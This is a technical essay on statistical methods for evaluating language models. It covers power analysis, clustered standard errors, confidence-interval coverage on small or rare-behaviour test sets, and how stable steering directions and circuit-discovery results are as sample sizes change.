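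Miller's example contains a small error. He assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Each variance is then 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so $\omega^2$ should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. His value of 1/9 would fit a correlation of one third. With $\omega^2$ corrected to 1/12, the answer is about 727 questions.

The assumption of noise-free scores matters far more. For single sampled answers that are either right or wrong, Miller gives $\sigma_A^2 = \sigma_B^2 = 1/6$. The bracket in the formula then rises from 1/9 to 4/9, and detecting the same three-point difference takes about 3,900 questions (or 3,600 with the corrected $\omega^2$). A thousand questions, which would be enough if scores were noise-free, are only about a quarter of that number.

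For behavioural rates there is a simpler way to use the formula. Each item changes by −1, 0 or +1, so when the net change is small, the bracket is nearly equal to the share of items that change. Miller's 4/9 corresponds to 44% of items coming out differently for the two models. A model that always gives its most probable answer has no random noise between runs, and an intervention may then change only 10% or 20% of items. The minimum detectable effects, in percentage points, are approximately:

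| Eligible items | 10% of items change | 20% change | 40% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| 250 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 4,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

*Biases in the Blind Spot* gives values for 20% that fit these, such as 8.9 points for 200 pairs and 3.1 for 1,600.

The share of items whose results change can matter as much as the size of the effect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares ways of helping a model answer 200 questions about long videos. One way of choosing video frames corrected 18 answers and made 17 correct ones wrong, so 17.5% of the items changed and the minimum detectable effect was 8.3 points. Adding evidence to the prompt changed only 2.5% to 7.5% of the items. The paper therefore treats a 3.0-point gain from added evidence as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from choosing frames.

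When very few items change, researchers need exact probabilities instead of the bell curve. If an intervention has no real effect, each changed item is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that all the changes go in the same direction, whichever it is, is 6.3% with five changed items and 3.1% with six, so at least six are needed to pass the 5% threshold. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) tested ways to make AI agents more reliable on sets of 60 tasks, where no observed improvement below ten points could have been significant. A method that truly fixed 5% of the tasks would have passed the test only 7.9% of the time, and detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks. Even a method that fixed 10% of the tasks and spoiled none would have passed only about 56% of the time.

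*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models treat groups fairly, was designed with these limits in mind. Its refusal test uses 50 pairs of prompts, up from 30, because the smaller set could detect only extreme unfairness. Even with 50 pairs, if 15 of them change, the true split between the directions must be at least 84 to 16 for an 80% chance of detection. For any subgroup with fewer than 25 pairs, the analysis program reports an interval and labels the sample insufficient instead of giving a verdict. This seems a good rule for sycophancy studies that break their results down by topic.

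A small test also exaggerates the effects it detects. With 120 items and 20% of them changing, a measured reduction must be at least about eight points to be significant. If the true reduction is four points, every significant measured reduction will be at least twice the true size.

The power calculation also helps interpret results that are barely significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models whose scores differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions from the HellaSwag benchmark. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance is 4.9% under one standard test, just below the 5% threshold, and 5.4% under another. Detecting a true gap of that size 80% of the time would take about twice as many questions.

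Kotawala made 40 such comparisons among five models on four benchmarks. All seven gaps of two points or less fell short of the 80% standard, and all 23 gaps above five points met it. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula used to calculate that factor to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired.

### Questions that come in groups

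If ten questions ask about the same passage and the model misunderstands the passage, it may get all ten wrong. The ten results then contain less information than ten results from separate passages. Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in c} d_i\Bigr)^2}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the score of item $i$ minus the average over all items, and the inner sum runs over the items in cluster $c$. If the scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, these differences add up, and squaring their sum makes the standard error larger. If the scores are unrelated, the differences partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If the scores within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single item.

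Miller compared standard errors that account for related questions with standard errors that treat every question as independent, using results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in several languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the first standard error to the second gives the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

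| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP is therefore about as informative as a thousand unrelated questions, although it has nearly ten times as many. RACE-H loses little information to clustering, even though it also has more than three questions per passage. The number of questions per cluster is a poor guide to the correction on its own, so researchers have to calculate the correction from their own results. These ratios are for accuracy, and a model's tendency to give way to an objection might depend on the passage either more or less than its accuracy does.

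To compare a model before and after an intervention, the researcher applies the same formula to the change on each item. A passage that is hard for both versions of the model then causes no problem, but one on which steering works unusually well still does. Kotawala found that clustering can matter even when the correlation within clusters is small, if the clusters are large. MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, has 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. Across nine comparisons between neighbouring models on its leaderboard, the median correlation within subjects was only 0.001, yet this nearly doubled the number of questions needed. In one comparison, where the gap between the models came mostly from certain subjects, the number rose from 432 to 13,621.

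Whether subjects should count as clusters depends on the claim. If the claim is that one model would beat another on subjects outside MMLU-Pro, the evidence comes from only 14 subjects, so the larger number, from clustering by subject, is the right one. But if any new version of the test would cover the same 14 subjects, the choice of subjects isn't random and the correction is too severe. The case for clustering is clearer for questions that share a passage or image, because a new test would nearly always use new ones.

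### Asking the same question again

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists other causes of variation between runs, including hardware and the evaluation procedure itself. Collecting $K$ answers per question and averaging them reduces this noise. The variance of the measured rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{K}\right),$$

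where $x$ is the model's true rate on a single question and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average noise in one answer. Only the second term shrinks as $K$ grows. The first comes from having drawn these questions and not others, and repeating the questions doesn't affect it.

Miller's example assumes that the true rates on individual questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is 1/6. With 1,000 questions, one answer each gives a margin of 3.1 points, two give 2.5 and four give 2.2. More repetitions cannot bring it below 1.8. Collecting the same 4,000 answers from 4,000 different questions would reduce the margin to 1.5 points. For a given number of answers, new questions are always at least as good as repeated ones, so repetition makes sense mainly when no more questions are available.

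How much repetition helps depends on the task. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a statistical model to separate the two kinds of variation. It describes two tasks on which the tested models averaged about 83%, one with questions about small tables and one about the validity of logical arguments. Models answered the same question more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, and their success varied more from one table question to another. Repeated answers would therefore improve precision more on the logic task.

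Setting the model to always choose its most probable word nearly removes the noise, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce variance. In his example, the model goes from getting one question right 60% of the time to always getting it right, and from getting another right 40% of the time to never getting it right. The noise turns into variation between questions, which repeating each question can't reduce. The setting can also change the measured rate. If the questions' true rates are spread evenly from one third to 1, the average is 67%, but always choosing the most probable answer would raise it to 75%. A behavioural rate measured this way describes the model under that setting, and users may run it under another.

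For multiple-choice questions, it is better to use the probability the model assigns to each answer as the score, which removes the noise without altering the model's behaviour. Whichever method they use, researchers should average the answers to each question first and then compute the standard error across questions. Treating four answers to each of 1,000 questions as 4,000 independent items would make the margin of error too small.

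### Testing many settings

A test with a 5% risk of a false positive has that risk every time someone runs it. If a researcher tests twenty useless settings and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. In practice the settings share the same items and the same unmodified model, so their results tend to be correlated and the chance is probably somewhat lower. The correlation doesn't change the expected number of false positives. If none of the 236 conditions in the arithmetic-game study had any effect, a 5% test on each would flag about twelve on average, about six of them as improvements.

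The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For twenty settings, the threshold for each test becomes 0.25%. With 1,000 items, 20% of which change, this raises the minimum detectable effect from 4.0 points to 5.5. For the 40 comparisons that Kotawala made, the correction multiplied the required number of questions by 2.11 and increased the number of comparisons that had too few questions from 11 to 14. *Biases in the Blind Spot* ran between 30 and 190 tests on each model. At a threshold of 0.1%, typical for that study, the minimum detectable effect for 800 pairs is 6.5 points instead of 4.4.

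Repeatedly checking results as they come in and stopping when they become significant is another way of running many tests. Kotawala calculated that allowing for such continuous checking roughly doubles the number of questions needed on MMLU-Pro. Fixing the number of items beforehand avoids the problem.

A researcher who chooses the setting on a calibration split doesn't need the correction, because they run only one significance test on the held-out items and can use the full 5% threshold.

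Official guidance published in July 2026 recommends this kind of separation, but with a small test split. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It advises evaluators to use power analysis, report standard errors or intervals, and tune prompts and settings on data not used for the final result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. With 1,000 items, this leaves 200 to 300 for the reported rate and gives a margin of 5.7 to 6.9 points at a rate of 50%, before any ineligible items are removed.

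That is a poor division for a study whose main result is a rate. The guidance presents the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters, so a researcher with many items can put a larger share into the test. The guidance is mainly about measuring capabilities and explicitly excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Sycophancy rates are propensity measurements. Both the guidance and the draft NIST practices it builds on concern automated benchmarks. NIST released the draft practices for comment in January 2026 and introduced them in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

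### Is a benchmark a random sample?

People write benchmark questions, generate them from databases or pick them because models find them difficult, rather than drawing them from a list of all possible questions. One could object that these questions aren't a random sample of anything, so a margin of error based on random sampling has no clear meaning.

The uncertainty in a rate depends partly on what the rate is meant to describe. NIST distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, performance on exactly these questions, and generalized accuracy, performance on the wider range of questions like them. The questions are fixed for benchmark accuracy, so the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers. Kotawala likewise argues that, without a larger population to generalize to, the gap between two models on a set of questions is a fixed quantity and needs no statistical test. If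 a deterministic model drops 82 of 163 correct answers, its rate on those questions is 50.3%, with no margin of error.

Most researchers want to show that an intervention reduces sycophancy in general, not just that it changed 163 particular answers. That claim covers questions they didn't test, so it requires an assumption about how those questions relate to the ones they did. The weakest such assumption is that the same people could have produced another set of questions by the same process. The sampling margin then estimates how much the rate would differ between such sets. NIST found that intervals are wider for generalized accuracy, which covers this wider range of questions, than for benchmark accuracy, and that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider range.

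The objection does hold for generalizing from questions like these to what real users ask. Trivia questions with scripted objections may give a rate far from the one in ordinary conversations, and adding more trivia wouldn't reveal the difference. The margin of error doesn't include that difference, so it's best understood as the minimum uncertainty in any claim about users.

Splitting a dataset at random does involve a real random draw. If a researcher picks 163 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions at random, the unmodified model's rate on them estimates its rate on all 817, and the researcher doesn't have to assume an imaginary population of questions. The margin of error at a rate of 50% is then 6.9 points instead of 7.7, because the sample already contains a fifth of the 817 questions.

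## What simulations show about confidence intervals on small test sets

The margins of error in the previous section assume a bell curve and use the observed rate in place of the true one. Both approximations work well for a rate near 50% on 1,000 items, but with few items or a rare behaviour they can make the interval far too narrow.

Simulations can check how often confidence intervals contain the true rate of a behaviour, which is unknown for a real model. The researcher chooses a true rate, say 30%. A computer then generates a test set of 100 items, each with a 30% chance of showing the behaviour, builds a 95% interval from the result and checks whether the interval contains 30%. After thousands of test sets, the share of intervals that contain 30% is the coverage, which should be about 95%.

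Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran this kind of experiment for language model evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem). They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), which made 80,000 test sets in total. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

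The normal interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 items and less often at smaller sizes. At 20 items, it contained the true rate 85.1% of the time on average, according to *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012). Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test items, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval stayed close to 95% at every size.

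Some of the shortfall comes from test sets in which the behaviour occurs on no items or on all of them. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the normal interval has no width and misses the true rate. If all true rates are equally likely, then all counts from 0 to $n$ are equally likely too, and the interval has no width in $2/(n+1)$ of test sets. That is half of test sets with 3 items, 18% of those with 10 and 2% of those with 100.

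### Three other intervals

The Wilson interval contains every true rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate $\hat p$, where the standard error is calculated from $p$ itself. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

This interval is centred on the observed rate after adding about four items, two showing the behaviour and two not. This keeps its width from shrinking to zero.

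The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If a model drops 2 of 20 correct answers, the upper end of the 95% interval is the true rate at which two or fewer drops would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which two or more would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval's coverage is always at least 95%, but it's usually wider than necessary.

The Beta-Bernoulli interval is the Bayesian one. It starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. After $s$ occurrences in $n$ items, the probabilities of the different rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 2 dropped answers out of 20, the four methods give:

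| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal | −3.1% to 23.1% |
| Wilson | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 3.0% to 30.4% |

The normal interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate, and its upper limit is about seven points lower than those of the other intervals. The choice of interval matters much less when the sample is larger and the rate is near 50%. For example, Llama-3.1-8B dropped 211 of 351 answers on PopQA, which gives a normal interval of 55.0% to 65.2% and a Wilson interval of 54.9% to 65.1%.

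### Rare behaviours

The number of items is a poor guide to whether the normal interval will work, because the true rate matters too. For a fixed true rate, the coverage can be calculated exactly by adding up the probabilities of all the counts whose intervals contain it:

| Eligible items | True rate | Expected occurrences | Normal coverage | Wilson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
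| 100 | 5% | 5 | 87.7% | 96.6% |
| 120 | 5% | 6 | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| 120 | 1% | 1.2 | 69.9% | 96.7% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 92.7% | 96.4% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 94.6% | 94.6% |

Coverage is worse with 1,000 items at a 1% rate than with 100 items at a 50% rate. It is also erratic. At a 5% rate, it rises by almost six percentage points when the test grows from 100 items to 120. The count of items that show the behaviour must be a whole number, so a small change in test size can move a fairly likely count into or out of the set of counts whose intervals contain the true rate. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) explains that, for the same reason, no method can have exactly 95% coverage at every true rate.

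In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found the same pattern in simulations with fixed true rates from 50% to 95%. At the higher rates with fewer than 50 items, the normal interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. The interval has the same coverage at a 5% rate as at a 95% rate, so these results also apply to rare behaviours.

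These cases matter to a researcher who wants to show that a rate is low, since even an imprecise interval can have a useful upper end. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) gives an argument for discounting them, which is that no interval from so few items is precise enough to be useful. It requires the margin of error to be small relative to the rate, for instance at most half of it, and finds that the common intervals then perform similarly. In one of its comparisons, the normal interval was inferior below 240 items, but no interval met the precision requirement at those sizes. That's a good reason to collect more items when the aim is to measure a rare rate.

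### When the behaviour never occurs

Suppose a steered model keeps all of its correct answers on 120 eligible items. The normal interval is 0% to 0%, which would mean that steering has certainly removed the behaviour. But if the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

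Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It gives an upper bound of about 2.5% for 0 in 120 and 0.3% for 0 in 1,000. These are one-sided 95% bounds, which allow a 5% chance that the bound falls below the true rate. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval allows only a 2.5% chance of this, so its upper ends are slightly higher, at 3.0% and 0.37%.

A researcher who sees no cases in 120 items can claim that the rate is probably below 2.5%, but not that the behaviour is gone. If a million users objected to correct answers, a true rate of 2.5% would mean 25,000 dropped answers. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the researcher would need about 3,000 eligible items with no cases. Getting that many takes about 8,500 questions with a model that answers 35.1% of them correctly, as Llama-3.1-8B did.

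The starting rate also matters. A drop from 60% to zero on 120 items is overwhelming evidence of a large reduction, though it doesn't prove removal. But if the starting rate was only 1%, there would be a 30% chance of seeing no cases in 120 items even without an intervention.

The rule of three also assumes independent items. Suresh and colleagues found no refusals in 704 picture-description requests, which gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the refusal rate if each request counts separately. If a model always responds the same way to all four wordings for a picture, there are only 176 independent results and the bound is 1.7%.

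### Clustered items

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups, with each group's true rate varying around the model's overall rate. On small test sets, both the ordinary normal interval and the one with clustered standard errors had too little coverage. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every size.

However, the results within each of their simulated groups were unusually similar. The formula they used to generate the groups implies an average correlation of about 0.6 between two results in the same group. The standard errors that Miller reports imply correlations of roughly 0.1 for RACE-H, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.5 for DROP. The clustered standard error would probably have done better with more typical data.

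Anglin tested a non-Bayesian method for clustered data that works well, although Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no such method that is readily available. It uses the Wilson formula with an adjusted number of items. Suppose 20 people each wrote 30 texts, and a classifier's results on one person's texts have a correlation of 0.1. Dividing the 600 texts by 1 + 0.1 × 29 gives an effective sample of about 154. A further correction for having only 20 people reduces this to about 135. In Anglin's simulations with about this many texts and a similar correlation, using both corrections gave approximately the right coverage. For the closely related Agresti–Coull interval, coverage was 93.0% with the first correction alone and 94.7% with both.

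### Comparing two models

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons of two models on separate test sets, drawing both true rates at random. The normal interval for the difference again had coverage well below 95% on small test sets, while the Bayesian interval did well. They found the same when both models answered the same questions and the interval accounted for the pairing.

These experiments have limited relevance to steering because two rates drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by 33 points on average, which is more than most interventions achieve. When Bowyer and colleagues instead gave both models the same true rate, the paired normal interval and the Bayesian one had very similar coverage. The Bayesian interval did better when the difference was larger. The normal interval may therefore perform better for a small steering effect than the main results suggest.

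In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested more methods on simulated data and samples from real benchmarks. A simple formula by Bonett and Price did best for paired results that are either right or wrong. It had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method, which got worse beyond about 125 items. That method draws 10,000 pairs of possible true rates and weights them by how well they fit the results. Fewer of the pairs fit when there are more items, which may be why the method gets worse.

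The Bonett–Price method adds one to the number of items that improved, one to the number that got worse, and two to the total, then uses the usual paired formula. Suppose steering fixes 5 of 60 items and spoils none. The normal interval for the improvement is 1.3 to 15.3 points, which looks significant, but the Bonett–Price interval is −0.1 to 16.2 points, which includes zero. This agrees with the exact test described earlier, in which five changes in the same direction weren't quite enough for significance.

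### How much of this is a disagreement with Miller?

Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with "a large number of questions". He doesn't give a minimum, but one of his invented examples has 164 questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the approximation for tests with thousands of items and don't give an exact cut-off either. They argue that researchers should use methods that work at any size, because it's hard to know in advance whether a test is large enough.

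The choice between the normal and Wilson intervals makes little difference for the overall rate in Miller's example. If a model gets 137 of 164 questions right, the normal interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%. The choice matters more for rare behaviours. If the model shows a behaviour on 2 of the 164 questions, the normal interval is −0.5% to 2.9% and the Wilson interval is 0.3% to 4.3%, so the normal interval understates how common the behaviour might be. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason not to use it for any single rate.

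They also differ over large benchmarks made of smaller tasks. Bowyer and colleagues argue that results from different tasks can't be independent draws from one distribution, so researchers should analyse each task separately. This is too strong, because if someone draws questions at random from a mixture of tasks, the results are independent draws from that mixture, and their average is a good estimate of the overall rate. But many papers also report a rate for each task, and the size of the whole benchmark doesn't make those rates more precise.

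A test with 1,000 questions can become a small one when only the questions the model answers correctly are eligible and the results are split by topic. If the model answers 35% correctly, 350 questions are eligible, or 35 for each of ten equal topics. If steering has reduced the rate of dropped answers to 5%, the expected number per topic is below two, and the normal interval's coverage is about 83%. The 163-question TruthfulQA test split has an average of only about four questions in each of its 38 categories.

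### What simulations can't show

Coverage depends on which true rates the researcher simulates. Bowyer and colleagues' 92.5% is an average over all rates from 0 to 1, and it would be closer to 95% if they had simulated only rates near 0.5. Their main experiments also favour the Bayesian intervals, which assume that all true rates are equally likely. The simulation generates rates in the same way, so the average coverage of these intervals has to be 95%.

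Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried fixed true rates and true rates concentrated around 50%, 83% and 17%. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide on small tests, but the problem mostly disappeared as the tests grew. These checks are better evidence for the Bayesian intervals than the main experiments are.

In all these simulations, the items are a fair sample and the scores are correct, but a language model judge may score some items incorrectly. In one of Arawjo's examples, a judge agreed substantially with human raters, yet its scores differed significantly between four groups of texts when the human scores did not.

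A better interval doesn't correct for choosing the best setting on the test items either. In the earlier example of twenty useless settings, a 95% Wilson interval for the setting with the lowest rate would contain the true rate of 50% only about 56% of the time.

If leakage lowers the measured rate from 50% to 45%, a 95% interval contains the true rate about 83% of the time with 100 items but only 11% of the time with 1,000, because the interval is narrower with more items.

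## How much fitted directions change when the calibration items change

The confidence intervals in the last two sections describe how a rate would vary if the researcher drew different test items. Different calibration items would also change the result, because they would produce a different steering direction. How much the direction would change depends on the number of calibration items and on how much the direction varies from item to item.

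### The expected error of a direction

Suppose a researcher fits a direction by averaging the paired activation differences from $n$ calibration items. As $n$ grows, this average approaches a vector $\mu$, the true direction. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that a direction running from the average of $N$ random examples to a fixed average has a total variance equal to that of one random example divided by $N$. The same argument works for paired differences, so the expected squared distance between the estimate and $\mu$ is $V/n$, where $V$ is the variance of a single item's difference, summed over all coordinates.

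Activations have thousands of coordinates, so an error that is spread over them lies almost entirely at right angles to $\mu$. The true direction, the error and the estimate then form a right-angled triangle, and the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the truth is

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + V/n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+T/n}}, \qquad T = \frac{V}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}.$$

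A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. $T$ measures how much the items disagree. If $T$ is 25, the noise in a single item's difference is typically five times as long as the shift the researcher is looking for. The formula then gives:

| Calibration items | Cosine with the true direction | Angle | Cosine between two separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|
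| 50 | 0.82 | 35° | 0.67 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 18° | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 9° | 0.98 |

The last column compares two directions fitted on different sets of items. Both contain errors, so their cosine is lower, at $1/(1+T/n)$.

The formula assumes that the items are independent and that the noise is spread over many coordinates. If most of the noise lies along a few coordinates, the cosine will vary a lot between draws of items. The "true direction" is only what items of this kind would give on average. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, where A always meant taboo, more items of the same kind would have given a more precise estimate of a direction that partly represented letters.

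If the researcher compares two separate groups instead of pairs, unequal group sizes make the estimate less precise. If both groups are equally variable, a set like Suresh and colleagues', with perhaps 700 refusals among 5,000 examples, is only about as informative as 2,400 examples divided evenly.

Noise also makes a direction too long. *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (2026) derives this exactly for vectors of length one. If their true average has length $A$, the squared length of the average of $n$ of them is expected to be

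$$A^2 + \frac{1-A^2}{n}.$$

In the example with $T = 25$, a direction fitted on 50 items is about 22% too long, and one fitted on 1,000 items is about 1% too long. A researcher who estimates $T$ from a small sample without subtracting this excess will therefore overestimate the direction's precision.

### What resampling experiments found

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly steering directions in Llama-2-7B-Chat stabilise as the number of activation pairs increases. Braun used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, such as whether it prefers ten dollars now to a hundred dollars in a week. For each set, Braun computed a reference direction from 500 activation pairs, then compared it with directions computed from random subsets, 25 at each of ten sizes from 15 to 150 pairs.

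Most of the 36 directions had a cosine above 0.9 with the reference at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150, but some converged much more slowly. The directions that steered the model best tended to converge fastest, which makes sense because both improve when the differences from individual pairs point the same way. Braun chose 250 pairs for the thesis's other experiments.

These cosines are slightly too high as measures of accuracy, because each subset came from the same 500 pairs as the reference and shared some of its errors. A subset of all 500 would have scored exactly 1. Allowing for the overlap, the expected cosine with the reference is

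$$\sqrt{\frac{1+T/500}{1+T/n}}.$$

A value of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to a $T$ of about 24 and a cosine of 0.93 with the true direction. So for most of Braun's question sets $T$ was probably below 24, and 25 is a realistic, slightly pessimistic value to use in examples.

In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) built directions that make Arabic models answer in a dialect instead of the formal standard language. They recomputed the direction for the Cairo dialect using between 1,000 and 12,000 sentence pairs. At the layers they used for steering, the directions from 4,000 or more pairs were nearly identical to the one from all 12,000.

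A direction doesn't necessarily need 4,000 pairs. Elozeiri and colleagues note that even their smallest sample gave the same broad direction. With a $T$ of 25, the cosine with the 12,000-pair reference would be 0.99 for a direction from 1,000 pairs and 0.998 for one from 4,000. Elozeiri and colleagues call the 4,000-pair direction equivalent for steering, but this test compared only the angles between directions and didn't measure the dialect of the resulting text.

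### Are fifty examples enough?

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that the estimate of a direction stops improving at about fifty examples. Their direction runs from the activations for wrong answers to those for correct ones. They use it to choose between candidate answers, without steering the model. On a set of school science questions, increasing the examples from 50 to 100 left Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy at 60.6% and lowered Gemma-2-2B's from 67.8% to 65.6%.

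They also report a higher signal-to-noise ratio with 50 examples than with 100 for every model. In their table, it fell from 10.0 to 9.7 for Gemma but stayed at 8.4 for Qwen. They suggest that larger samples include more borderline questions, but a random sample of 100 shouldn't contain a larger share of them than a random sample of 50.

The likelier explanation is how they define the ratio. They divide the length of the average difference by the typical standard deviation of one coordinate, and they don't adjust for the number of examples. Noise lengthens the average, and it does so more when there are fewer examples. If $D$ is the number of coordinates and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each, the expected squared ratio is about

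$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{D}{n}.$$

The second term shrinks as $n$ grows, so the ratio should fall even as the direction improves. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 1,536 coordinates per layer and Gemma-2-2B has 2,304. With 50 examples, a direction made of pure noise would therefore score about 5.5 for Qwen and 6.8 for Gemma. The formula predicts larger falls than the table shows, so chance or unequal variances may also have affected the results.

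Subtracting the noise term from the 100-example ratios gives a $T$ of at least 28 for Qwen and 32 for Gemma. The directions from 50 examples would then have a cosine of at most about 0.8 with the true directions, and those from 100 examples at most about 0.88. By this estimate, the directions were still improving when Armstrong and colleagues stopped adding examples.

Accuracy may have levelled off anyway, because a rough direction can be enough to pick the best of a few answers. Fifty examples were enough to beat the baseline of choosing the model's most probable answer. In the main comparison, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 61.1% for Qwen and from 44.4% to 66.5% for Gemma. But two sample sizes and two tabulated models are weak evidence for a general limit, and the result may not apply to steering directions, which are used to change a model's output rather than to choose among answers.

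### Stable directions and effective ones

One direction in the same experiments was very stable but nearly useless for choosing correct answers. It ran from the activations for a question with no answer to those for the question with its correct answer. It was much more consistent across examples than the direction from wrong to correct answers, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 49.4 for Qwen compared with 9.0. By the same calculation as before, estimating it from fifty examples would give a cosine of about 0.99 with its true value. Yet it chose the correct answer only 35.1% of the time, which was worse than the baseline. Armstrong and colleagues explain that it mostly represented the presence of an answer, whether correct or wrong.

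Braun built directions from seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The directions for a given behaviour differed noticeably but steered about equally well overall. Resampling items within one prompt format wouldn't have revealed these other directions.

More data can also change the best steering strength. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, pirate speech and sycophancy. The behaviour peaked at a low steering strength when directions were built from few examples, but with more examples it kept increasing as the steering strength rose. The paper plots this result for only one behaviour, a vegan persona, so it isn't clear how general it is.

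They also found that the raw difference between the two sets of activations shrank as they added examples, as expected from the formula for length, even though steering improved. In the example with $T = 25$, noise makes up a third of the squared length of a direction from 50 items. A direction with less noise can be used at higher steering strengths, because increasing the strength multiplies the noise along with the useful part, and the noise may spoil the text before the behaviour peaks.

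A researcher who chooses a steering strength in a small pilot should therefore choose it again after refitting the direction on more items. Comparing two sample sizes at one fixed strength could also hide the benefit of the larger sample. The relationship may be different for other methods. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to steer towards any described concept and found that stronger steering partly compensated for having few training concepts.

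### Component lists are less stable

Few studies have tested attribution patching by resampling, and the main ones use simple tasks such as matching a verb to its subject. Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by resampling the original items with replacement, and their repeated searches shared 56% of their connections on average. They also measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, without the gradient approximation, and found that a single connection's effect varied widely between inputs. A better approximation can't remove that variation, so the remedy is to average over more items.

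*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that a better score can make the lists of connections more consistent between samples. It drew four samples of 1,000 items from about 10,000 and compared the resulting lists in four models. The usual method multiplies a connection's total change in activation by an average gradient. The new score splits that change into small steps and multiplies each step by the gradient at that point. Lists made with the new score overlapped with each other at least as much as lists made with the usual method did, and often more.

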